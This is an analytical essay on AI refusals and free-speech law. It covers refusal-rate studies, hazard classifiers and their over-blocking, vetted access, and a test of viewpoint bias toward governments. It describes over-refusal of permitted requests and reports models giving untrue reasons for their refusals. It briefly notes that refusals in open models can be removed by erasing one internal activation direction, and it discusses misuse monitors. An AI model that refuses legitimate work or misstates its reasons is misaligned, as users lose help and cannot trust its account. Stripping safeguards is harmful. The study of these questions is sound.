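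A chatbot's refusal to write a crude toast is more like a subsidy that leaves out one subject than a tax. The crude toast is no harder to write than it was a few years ago, when everyone wrote toasts without a chatbot, while polite toasts have become easier. American law is fairly tolerant of selective subsidies, even when the government provides them. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress could give charities a tax benefit without extending it to their lobbying. However, a government subsidy may not aim to suppress dangerous ideas.

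This reply to SpeechMap will get weaker if AI becomes the normal way to write, because whether a refusal counts as a tax or a withheld subsidy depends on what people treat as an ordinary part of writing. Nobody today would say that a company that refused to sell paper to satirists was merely declining to subsidize them.

### Whether another model will help

The burden on users therefore depends mainly on whether models refuse the same requests. If five models each refuse 10 percent of requests for crude toasts, and their refusals are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse the same toast is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all refuse exactly the same toasts, the chance is one in ten.

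In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that promotes free expression, examined the usage policies of six leading AI systems and the systems' responses to prompts. It concluded that broad, vague rules often led to undue restrictions. When it repeated the study in April 2025, some models had become more open.

For *That Violates My Policies*, a longer report from October 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects including elections, human rights and misinformation. Outright refusals had become rare. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had improved noticeably since 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 got a perfect score. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen3, which refused systematically. The researchers connect this with Chinese regulation, so Qwen3's refusals are not good evidence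 of what companies choose for themselves.

These results suggest that a student who wants the essay on drugs can usually find a model to write it. But the sample is so small that a model that answers all 64 prompts could still refuse nearly 5 percent of similar requests, at 95 percent confidence. The prompts also concerned public controversies, so we can learn little from them about how models handle requests for sex scenes or crude jokes.

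The report also found that most of the models were more likely to set out arguments in the abstract than to write a social media post in the user's voice. The researchers suggest that companies are more cautious about text that could reach a wide public. That worry is understandable, but it means the models were least helpful to people who wanted to say something themselves. A student who asks for a post arguing for legalization, for example, may get only an explanation of the arguments. The researchers also found modest evidence of models adding arguments against the position they had been asked to defend, which makes posting slightly harder because the user has to delete them.

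The report attributes the differences between models mostly to company design, on the grounds that the training data probably don't vary much. That may be so, but the report also complains that no company discloses its training data, so it is hard to be sure.

Refusal rates also change over time. Dai and colleagues got their figures on Wikipedia text from AI Watchman, a system that prompts models every two weeks to repeat the same passages and publishes the results. Most of the topics came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, but 20 are subjects heavily censored on the Chinese internet. The refusal rates of 1.2 to 3.9 percent amount to about 40 to 120 of the 3,121 passages in a full run.

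That rate is low, but the test is easy. Wikipedia is about as neutral as writing gets, and repeating a passage doesn't require the model to express an opinion. A model that refuses even this would probably refuse to write a polemic on the same subject, so the figures likely understate how often models refuse people who want to write something contentious.

GPT-5 refused less than its predecessor GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But in early September 2025 GPT-5 began to refuse passages about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion pills by mail. Only repeated testing could have revealed this timing. Dai and colleagues do not claim that the bill caused the change, but if it did, a refusal that looked like a company's own choice was partly a response to legal risk.

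### Open weights and concentration

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer can no longer filter what it writes. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both open-weight, took the bottom two places in the Future of Free Speech ranking, which also counted transparency and usage policies. But users can remove trained refusals. In "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. When the researchers erased that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing and kept most of their other abilities.

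As long as good open-weight models exist, a group of companies can make a crude toast inconvenient to generate, but not impossible. Few people will modify a model to get a wedding toast, but a business can do it once and offer the result to everyone.

The number of available models can also overstate how much choice people have. Companies now build AI into e-mail, search engines and word processors, and people tend to use whatever AI is already there. Dozens of apps may run on one developer's model, so someone who switches apps may get the same refusal. Competing companies can also depend on the same suppliers. In July 2025 the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid many adult games under pressure from payment companies. An AI service that wanted to sell erotica would need those payment companies too.

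The tax SpeechMap describes currently looks small for most subjects and most users. It is probably largest for sexual material, which companies share commercial reasons to refuse, and for people who can't easily write on their own or switch to another tool. Both are reasons to want companies to behave better, and there are at least three ways to ask them to.

### Common-carrier duties

A *common carrier*, such as a railroad or a telephone company, must serve everyone on equal terms. Texas described social media platforms as common carriers when it passed its 2021 law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Why high court social media ruling will be hotly debated*, Alito distinguished in *Moody* between services that curate and those that only carry messages, such as Gmail and WhatsApp. He doubted that "passive receptacles" of other people's speech would get the same protection as curators.

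An AI model is a poor fit for common carrier status because it has no finished message to carry. A telephone company meets its duty by connecting the call. A developer required to fulfill every lawful request could answer a request for a crude toast with a bland one containing one mild joke, and a court would have to decide whether it was crude enough. The duty would also make it unlawful to sell a model that writes only for children. If the outputs count as the developer's speech, the duty would also conflict with the parade case.

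The idea makes more sense for the businesses that AI services depend on. A law could require payment companies, or firms that rent out computing power, to serve any lawful AI service regardless of what its model will write. These companies don't write anything themselves, and few people would think a payment company endorses a sex scene because it processed a card payment for the service that produced it. Such a law would not make any model write the scene, but it would protect the alternative services that make a refusal less of a burden for users.

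### Fair procedures for users

Balkin wants companies to give users fair procedures. For a refusal, these could mean telling the user that the model has declined, giving the actual rule behind the refusal, and offering a way to object. An individual appeal would seldom be worthwhile, because the user can rephrase the request in seconds and may need an answer soon. Objections would be more useful in bulk, as evidence that a rule is blocking requests it shouldn't. SpeechMap makes a compatible proposal, that companies publish how often each version of a model refuses on each topic.

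Companies could do all this voluntarily, but whether a legislature could require it is less clear. Both laws in *Moody* required platforms to explain their removals to users. One appeals court thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be an undue burden. The other thought the platforms only had to expand a complaints process they already had. The US Supreme Court did not decide the question and told the lower courts to ask whether the explanations would unduly burden expression.

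A model can easily write an explanation for a refusal, so requiring one would burden developers less than it burdened platforms. But the model's explanation may not match the developer's reason, so a law might do better to require that software attach a short label identifying the policy. Requiring statistics also carries a legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because those parts forced platforms to take positions on disputed subjects. Requiring only a total count of refusals might avoid that problem, but requiring companies to sort them into political categories could raise it again.

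Balkin (2023), in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, expects disputes like these to become common. He argues that when companies and users have conflicting interests in speech, the First Amendment will usually benefit the companies, including against laws meant to protect users. He predicts that reformers will respond by trying to *de-constitutionalize* the subject, which means persuading courts to treat it as ordinary policy and defer to legislatures. Courts did this with economic regulation after the New Deal, when they largely stopped striking down labor and business laws for violating freedom of contract.

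Davila's ruling illustrates Balkin's prediction, since it took personalized feeds largely out of constitutional law and left California free to regulate them. The danger is that if a legislature can require an AI company to explain its refusals because the company's products are not expressive, it may also be able to require refusals. Balkin expects the change to be only partial, and it would be wise to keep it partial for AI. A court could uphold a duty to disclose refusals without deciding that a model's answers have no constitutional protection.

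### Human-rights duties

Evelyn Aswad, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, starts from international law instead. In "The Future of Freedom of Expression Online" (2018), she considered what platforms would have to change if they followed the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these non-binding principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, whatever the local law requires. For speech, the standard is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information". A restriction must rest on a clear rule, serve one of the few aims listed in the article, and be necessary for that aim.

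Aswad breaks necessity down into steps a company can follow. It should first ask whether it can achieve its aim without restricting speech. If it can't, it should choose the least intrusive measure available, and then check that the measure works. Using Twitter's rules on hate speech as her example, she concluded that this was feasible and desirable.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues judged AI companies against the same body of law. They found that the companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation were mostly vague and did not identify a legitimate aim. They gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta some credit on necessity for trying to refuse less often and to represent more viewpoints. Grok 4 had a perfect score on the prompts but only 65.2 percent in the full ranking, where it still came first.

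Aswad's steps lead to practical alternatives to refusing the novelist. If the developer wants to keep sexual material away from children, it could check ages or let adults switch the material on. If it wants to sell to schools, it could give them a stricter setting. It would have good grounds to refuse every adult only if these alternatives failed.

Aswad's test is less suited to commercial refusals. Article 19 allows restrictions that protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals, but it does not mention brand image. Applied literally, it would forbid a developer to turn down erotica simply because it finds the business distasteful, a rule nobody expects a greeting-card company to follow. Aswad was writing about platforms, which interfere with existing speech, and it is doubtful that a company violates anyone's freedom of expression whenever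 it declines to write something. Her test is more appropriate when the user brings a draft, or when people rely so heavily on a few developers for writing that a shared refusal leaves them without a realistic alternative. A small company with an unusual product should be able to refuse for reasons that Article 19 does not list.

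## Hazard filters

Companies block requests about growing a virus because they fear that someone will use the answer to hurt people, whereas they usually decline to write a crude toast to protect their reputation. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it described the danger as *uplift*, meaning that the model helps someone cause serious harm in ways that other sources, such as a search engine, could not.

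A third classifier looks for *distillation*, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic argues that someone could release the copy without safeguards. That danger is much less direct, and the classifier also protects the company from competitors, so the case for it is more mixed.

Hazard filters are meant to prevent AI from helping with dangerous acts, rather than to suppress ideas. A filter on bomb-making is a content-based restriction, but it doesn't have to favor any viewpoint. It can refuse the same instructions to an anarchist and a police trainer, while still giving either of them an essay on why private citizens should be allowed to own explosives. This justification no longer applies when a filter blocks discussion. For example, telling a historian why the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program wouldn't help anyone build a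 weapon.

### What the law says about dangerous instructions

American law strongly protects people who argue for violence. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to a rally in Ohio, where he warned of possible "revengeance" against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence for political ends. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

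Under *Brandenburg*, the state could punish someone who urges an angry crowd to burn down a house. The test is a poor fit for a model's answer about a toxin, because the answer doesn't urge anyone to act and the user may not act for months, if ever. If *Brandenburg* were the only test, the First Amendment would protect nearly everything that hazard filters block.

Courts also treat some speech as part of a crime, or *speech integral to criminal conduct*. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union picketed an ice company in Kansas City to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. Stopping would have violated Missouri's law against restraint of trade, and the Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing. Similarly, if a model drafts a scam e-mail and the user sends it, the e-mail is part of the user's fraud. But in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court explained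 that soliciting or facilitating a crime requires intending that the crime take place. A developer whose model answers a stranger's chemistry question has no such intention.

The case closest to a how-to request is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A contract killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse, using advice from *Hit Man*, a manual sold by Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued the publisher. A trial judge dismissed the suit under *Brandenburg*, but a federal appeals court revived it, because a person can aid a murder by explaining how to commit one.

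For the purposes of its motion, Paladin had made the unusual concession that it intended the book to help criminals. The appeals court said that the First Amendment might well protect a publisher who merely foresaw that someone could misuse useful information. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided what Paladin had really intended.

A developer that forbids violent uses and pays for classifiers to prevent them looks nothing like Paladin, but a service that advertised an unfiltered model to would-be poisoners might resemble it. *Rice* is harder to apply when a user announces a plan to poison a relative and the model helps anyway, because the conversation shows the user's purpose but nobody at the company has read it. A 1999 federal law has a similar gap. Under that law, teaching someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction is a crime only if the teacher intends the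 lesson to further a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine article because of the harm it could cause, regardless of anyone's intentions. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish his article. Warren accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government seek injunctions to protect nuclear weapons data. Six months later a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article.

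Warren's reasoning did not depend on who would read Morland's article or why, so it could also cover a model that gives a stranger a dangerous design, even if the model pieced the design together from public sources. But the reasoning comes from one trial judge's temporary order, which no appeals court reviewed, and the Atomic Energy Act does not cover viruses or software.

A person could probably publish much of what hazard filters block without breaking the law. Eugene Volokh's "Crime-Facilitating Speech" (2005) proposes three exceptions to that freedom: information given to a few people who the speaker knows are likely criminals, information with almost no lawful use, and information that could help cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. Only the last would normally apply when a stranger asks about a subject with both good and bad uses, and courts have not adopted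 it as a general rule. A developer is free to withhold lawful information, but it can't defend a filter by saying that the law already forbids what the filter blocks.

### The harm principle and two objections

The usual moral defense of hazard filters is Mill's *harm principle*, under which society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Mill thought that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone who shouted it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

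He also thought a ban on poisons would be right if people bought them only to commit murder, but people want them for innocent purposes too, and a ban stops both kinds of buyer. He suggested that sellers label poisons and record who bought them and why. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poisons expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get.

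Instructions for making a weapon are more like Mill's poisons than the opinion about corn dealers. The argument for withholding them is strongest when a single misuse could kill many people. It does not support blocking material merely because it is offensive or its subject sounds frightening.

One objection is that the information is already public, as Morland's sources were. The Amazon researchers' work on Fable's cybersecurity filter in June raised the same problem, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic accepts the principle. Its proposed scale for rating *jailbreaks*, techniques that get past a model's safeguards, has four criteria, and a jailbreak scores low on one of them if widely available tools can already do the same thing.

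But a model can do more than repeat public facts. Unlike a library book, it can gather scattered facts, adapt them to a user's situation and correct the user's mistakes. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious person capabilities unavailable anywhere else. The objection therefore holds against blocking a fact in every pharmacology textbook, such as how botulinum toxin paralyzes a muscle, but it is much weaker against a filter that stops a model from coaching someone through months of laboratory work. And if a fact is easy to find, an honest user who is refused loses little more than the time it takes to look it up.

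The other objection is that defenders need the same help as attackers. Security engineers have to find flaws before criminals do. Anthropic itself points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from a component of snake venom.

This objection seems stronger for software than for biology. A company that finds a flaw in its own program can often fix it within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a virus does. Anthropic's changes have roughly followed that difference. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Professional biology research still goes to the weaker Opus models.

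### The safety margin

Honest and dishonest users may ask the same question in the same words, and a classifier cannot tell their intentions apart. Anthropic therefore blocks requests unless they look very clearly safe, even though it knows that some of those it blocks are probably harmless. It calls this approach a "safety margin".

The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that the classifier misses. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a technique that gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only low-risk material. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any of its earlier models.

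People whose requests fall inside the margin bear the burden of it, although they have done nothing wrong and Anthropic expects most of them to be honest. The bookseller in *Smith* would have dropped doubtful books for a similar reason, although he feared prison and Anthropic says it fears a catastrophe.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Over-blocking would be a serious problem even for a very accurate filter, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 99 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, which is about 5,000 requests.

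| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 5,000 | 5,099 |
| Answered | 1 | 994,900 | 994,901 |
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests and allows about 99.5 percent of harmless ones, yet about 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. For even half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter would have to block only about one harmless request in 10,000.

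The filter may still be worth using. It refuses about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. If each mistake wastes ten minutes of a user's time, users lose a little over eight hours for each harmful request stopped. Most harmful requests would never have led to an attack. If only one in 10,000 would have, users lose about 84,000 hours, or roughly 42 working years, for each attack prevented. Losing that much time would clearly be worthwhile to prevent an epidemic, but not to prevent the defacement of a website.

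A company deciding how wide to make its safety margin should look at the mistakes the margin adds for each extra harmful request it stops, which the overall average understates. Suppose a looser version of the same filter would catch 95 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly block only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Moving to the stricter version stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones. That is about 1,000 mistakes for each additional harmful request stopped, compared with an average of 50.

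### What Anthropic has published about its errors

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure counts correct blocks along with mistaken ones, so it is not an error rate. It also averages over many people who never mention biology. A biology student in June would have triggered the classifier almost every time, because the company had chosen to block nearly all biology questions.

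The company said it did this because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. When Fable returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that some users also complained that the model censored basic biology questions.

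To narrow the biology filter in August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and then retrained the classifier. This change cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent. In the invented example, an 85 percent cut in mistakes would reduce the wrongly blocked requests from 5,000 to 750, but 88 percent of all blocked requests would still be harmless.

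With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported a cut of about 60 percent in cybersecurity. It describes the figure inconsistently, as a fall in false positives in one place and a fall in all interventions per session in another. Part of the fall came from a rule change that allowed searches for vulnerabilities, and that part doesn't show whether the classifier has become better at applying the rule. Anthropic also described the 85 percent figure for biology inconsistently. The August announcement applied it to biology-related switches in general, and the September one applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

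None of these percentages includes a starting point. An 85 percent cut could take an error rate from 20 percent to 3 percent or from 2 percent to 0.3 percent, and a user would experience those two filters very differently.

Anthropic has published clearer figures for a system that monitors conversations without blocking them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates the safety of a conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, these ratings flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that the ratings and the classifier share.

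A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would be worse than the filter in the example if each flag blocked an answer. But the monitor flags a conversation after the user has received the answer, so a user flagged by mistake loses some privacy instead. Monitoring works well against someone who needs help over many conversations, because the company can close the account, but it comes too late if the first answer is enough to do the damage.

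### Vetted access

A developer can also give the full model to people it has checked. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to security teams and life scientists through two verification programs, and by default keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. This arrangement is close to Mill's register of poison buyers. It lets a vaccine laboratory do work the public filter would block, and leaves a record if someone misuses the model.

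Vetted access shifts the burden of over-blocking onto people without the right employer. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, but its life science program requires an existing service agreement. When Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 came out, only American organizations could get it. A nursing student, a retired chemist or a small laboratory in Kenya may have an equally good reason to ask for access but much less chance of getting it.

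Credentials are also an imperfect guide to a person's purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September Anthropic blocked scientists whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons, though the same research might have had a peaceful aim. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five such cases and notes that the company acted voluntarily, with no legal safeguards behind it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, the sort of person a verification program would probably admit. Verification therefore works best together with some monitoring of what people do.

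Anthropic runs its program for life scientists in partnership with the US government, which raises the same licensing question as the GPT-5.6 preview. If officials decide whom to admit, a rejected applicant may have a constitutional argument.

### Removing material from training

Filters and vetting depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so neither is much use for an open-weight model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its newest open-weight model.

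AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept its general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. On its test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released one 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts therefore lowered the score by about a tenth, while other improvements more than doubled it. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7 percent. The cuts kept the released model from becoming the strongest open model on this test, as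 the company said it wanted, but attackers can still download DeepSeek's higher-scoring model.

The modest effect is to be expected, because a model that learns how programs work will also learn a good deal about how they fail, even if its training data contains nothing about hacking. Removal may work better for biology, where danger depends more on specialized facts and where the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* held up well against further training.

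Removal has some advantages over a filter for users, since nobody monitors their questions and no classifier wrongly flags harmless requests as dangerous. But it affects defenders as much as attackers. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and the released model will be somewhat worse at this for everyone. Users also get no notice when removal has weakened an answer, because it looks like any other weak answer. A developer can correct an overbroad filter in weeks, as Anthropic did in August, but restoring missing knowledge requires more training.

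The Chinese government may have influenced Moonshot's choice. A week before the announcement, it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot must have settled its training data well before then, so the proposal itself probably did not cause the cuts, though the company may have known what officials wanted.

### Overbreadth and narrow tailoring as tests of quality

The constitutional idea of overbreadth is useful for judging a hazard filter even when the Constitution does not apply to it. A law is *overbroad* if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may properly forbid. In 1987 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Los Angeles airport rule against all "First Amendment activities" in the terminal, because it would have covered reading a newspaper or talking to a friend. Fable's launch filter had the same fault, because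 it covered nearly all of biology, far more than the danger it addressed.

The 98 percent in the example includes both accidental mistakes, like those a police officer makes in applying a good law, and requests the company chose to include in the rule as a safety margin. It is therefore not by itself a measure of overbreadth, and a fair assessment would count the two groups separately.

The other idea is *narrow tailoring*, which means looking for a less restrictive measure that would work about as well. By that standard, Anthropic's practice of passing a blocked question to a weaker model is much better than a refusal, because the nursing student still gets an answer and a malicious user gets less help. A safe completion is better than a refusal for the same reason. Monitoring may be enough where no single answer is very dangerous.

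A restriction should also achieve something. The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added in July looks poor by this standard. It interrupted routine programming more often to block a technique that, by the company's own account, exposed only flaws that weaker models could also find. The biology filter is easier to defend, because Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 can give help with biology that people couldn't get elsewhere.

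Anthropic argues that a broad filter was better than a delayed release. A court would not accept that argument from a government, because a state can't save an overbroad law by showing that it considered a broader one. The argument is more reasonable from a company that had no duty to release the model, but it justifies only a temporary measure, and it gets weaker the longer working biologists have to wait for a place in a verification program.

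Outsiders can't apply these tests properly with the figures companies now publish. A developer could take a random sample of blocked requests each month, remove anything that identifies the user, and ask independent experts how many were harmless and how many of those fell inside the deliberate margin. If the developer published the results by subject, outsiders would learn far more about the filter than they would from another percentage reduction, and attackers would learn very little they could use.

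## Viewpoint-based restrictions

A model that writes a speech for one party but refuses to write the same speech for its rival favors one side of a political argument, which a filter on bomb-making instructions does not do. Such refusals are among the most likely to be called censorship. American courts treat viewpoint discrimination as especially serious when a government is responsible for it.

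### Why the state may not take sides

In the early 1990s the University of Virginia paid the printing bills of student publications from a fund that students had to pay into. It refused to pay about $5,900 for *Wide Awake*, a magazine that discussed racism, eating disorders and other subjects from a Christian perspective. The Supreme Court ruled for the students, 5–4, in *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), calling viewpoint discrimination "an egregious form of content discrimination". The university did not have to fund student magazines, and it could have limited the fund to certain subjects. But if it paid for articles about racism, it could not exclude the ones written from a religious viewpoint.

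*Matal v. Tam* (2017) extended the idea to offensive speech. Simon Tam led an Asian American rock band called the Slants, a name he chose to weaken the force of a slur. The trademark office refused to register the name because federal law barred registration of trademarks that disparage people. All eight participating justices found the law unconstitutional. The government argued that the law was even-handed because it protected every group. Four of the justices replied that a rule against disparaging anyone still discriminates by viewpoint, since it permits praise and forbids criticism. By that reasoning, a statute that made AI models refuse to insult politicians would be viewpoint-based even if it protected every party equally.

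The rule is strict partly because officials have a stake in the arguments they regulate. A mayor gains little politically from a ban on all lamppost posters, but a ban on only those attacking the mayor may help the mayor win the next election. Silencing one side can also make the other look stronger, because readers who never see a reply may conclude that there isn't one.

A government may take sides when it speaks for itself. A health department can advertise against smoking without also paying for advertisements in favor of it. This exception matters for the AI systems that government agencies buy for their own use.

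### The same slant from a company

A developer could train a model to argue only for one party, much as a political magazine does. If a state ordered the developer to make the model more balanced, the developer would claim the same right to editorial discretion that a newspaper has.

Users resent viewpoint-based restrictions more than most other refusals. A best man who can't get a crude toast may find the developer prudish, but other best men get the same treatment. A student who can't get an essay against gun control, and learns that a classmate got one in favor, has been treated worse than someone on the other side of the debate. The developer can't claim to be avoiding politics, because its model helped the classmate. Scale adds to the grievance, since a slight bias in a model with a billion users could influence more people than an extreme bias in a small magazine.

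The complaint about a political slant is much weaker when the slant is open. Few people think a socialist magazine wrongs conservatives by rejecting their articles, because it never offered to print them. Developers usually present general-purpose models as useful to everyone, so a hidden political preference is a kind of broken promise as well as unequal treatment.

### Testing with paired prompts

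The usual way to look for viewpoint bias is to send a model two requests that differ only in the side they take. A tester might ask for an essay in favor of raising the minimum wage, and then for one against raising it, in otherwise identical words. Over many such pairs,

gap = (refusal rate for one side) − (refusal rate for the other side)

If a model refuses 20 of 100 requests from the left and 8 of 100 matching requests from the right, the measured gap is 12 percentage points. With samples this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points, so a gap probably exists, but its size is very uncertain.

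A gap can also have an innocent cause. Some pairs are unequal because one side's claim is false. If a model helps explain why vaccines don't cause autism but won't write a leaflet claiming that they do, its responses may reflect the evidence. A neutral policy can also affect the two sides differently. If a developer forbids insults based on religion, and one party's supporters use more of them, those supporters will meet more refusals. The training text may also contain many good essays for one side and few for the other, which could make the model worse at writing for the second side without anyone intending it.

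Testers can partly separate these explanations. They can ask questions that depend more on values than on facts, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote. They can also have people who don't know which side each request came from judge which requests the developer's written policy forbids. For an open-weight model, they can compare the version from initial training with the finished version. If the gap appears only in the finished version, the developer's later training probably caused it, though not necessarily on purpose.

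Counting refusals also misses differences in quality. A model could write essays on both sides of the minimum-wage debate but fill one with evidence and the other with apologies, and the difference in refusals would still be zero.

### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The largest recent test of this general kind compared countries instead of parties. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined whether models are less willing to criticize governments that punish criticism. The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, funds the Board through an independent trust. One of the models in the study was Meta's, but the Board says the company had no role in the research.

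In March 2026, the researchers queried ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five "restrictive" places, which actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five "permissive" ones, which have no such laws or seldom enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place they used four targets, such as a named leader, the leader's office, a ruling institution and the government in general.

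Two of the seven prompts asked for political criticism. One mentioned a protest in the country and asked for a flyer critiquing the target, and the other asked for a satirical limerick. Three more asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify violence against the target or satirize it. The researchers sent each prompt five times, for a total of 14,000 requests (10 × 10 × 4 × 7 × 5), and received 13,524 usable responses. All requests were in English and came from Australia. The researchers switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters to test the models themselves.

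On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests to criticize permissive governments and 34 percent of requests to criticize restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a figure of 45 percent for China. In a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between models, countries and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive governments. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from 2.8 to 27, because the analysis covered only ten countries.

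The averages conceal very different models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive governments | Refusals, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but treated the two groups of countries alike. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, never refused to criticize a permissive government but refused to criticize restrictive ones nearly a third of the time. The two Gemini models behaved quite differently even though they came from the same company, so a company's general attitude to free speech can't fully explain the differences between models.

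The reasons models gave for refusing were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia, and once said it could not criticize him "or any other specific political leader". But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the king of Thailand, saying this would violate laws against insulting a monarch (*lèse-majesté*), but no such law applied to a user in Australia.

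The results for the opinion questions were more complicated. Models refused 41 percent of them for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The models' explanations help reconcile these two tendencies. Of 232 responses advising against protest in restrictive countries, 57 percent mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of 145 such responses for permissive countries. Many of these answers seem to have been warnings about the police rather than expressions of approval for the government. Both differences are statistically weaker than the one for refusals, and they come mostly from the few models that answer such questions freely.

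Requests involving violence showed no real difference. Models refused 94 percent of them for permissive governments and 92 percent for restrictive ones.

### What could explain the pattern

The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. It suggests that models may learn caution from their training text, that later training may make them more cautious, and that companies may have deliberately restricted some subjects. It suspects that training text explains the weaker patterns and that later training explains the more consistent ones.

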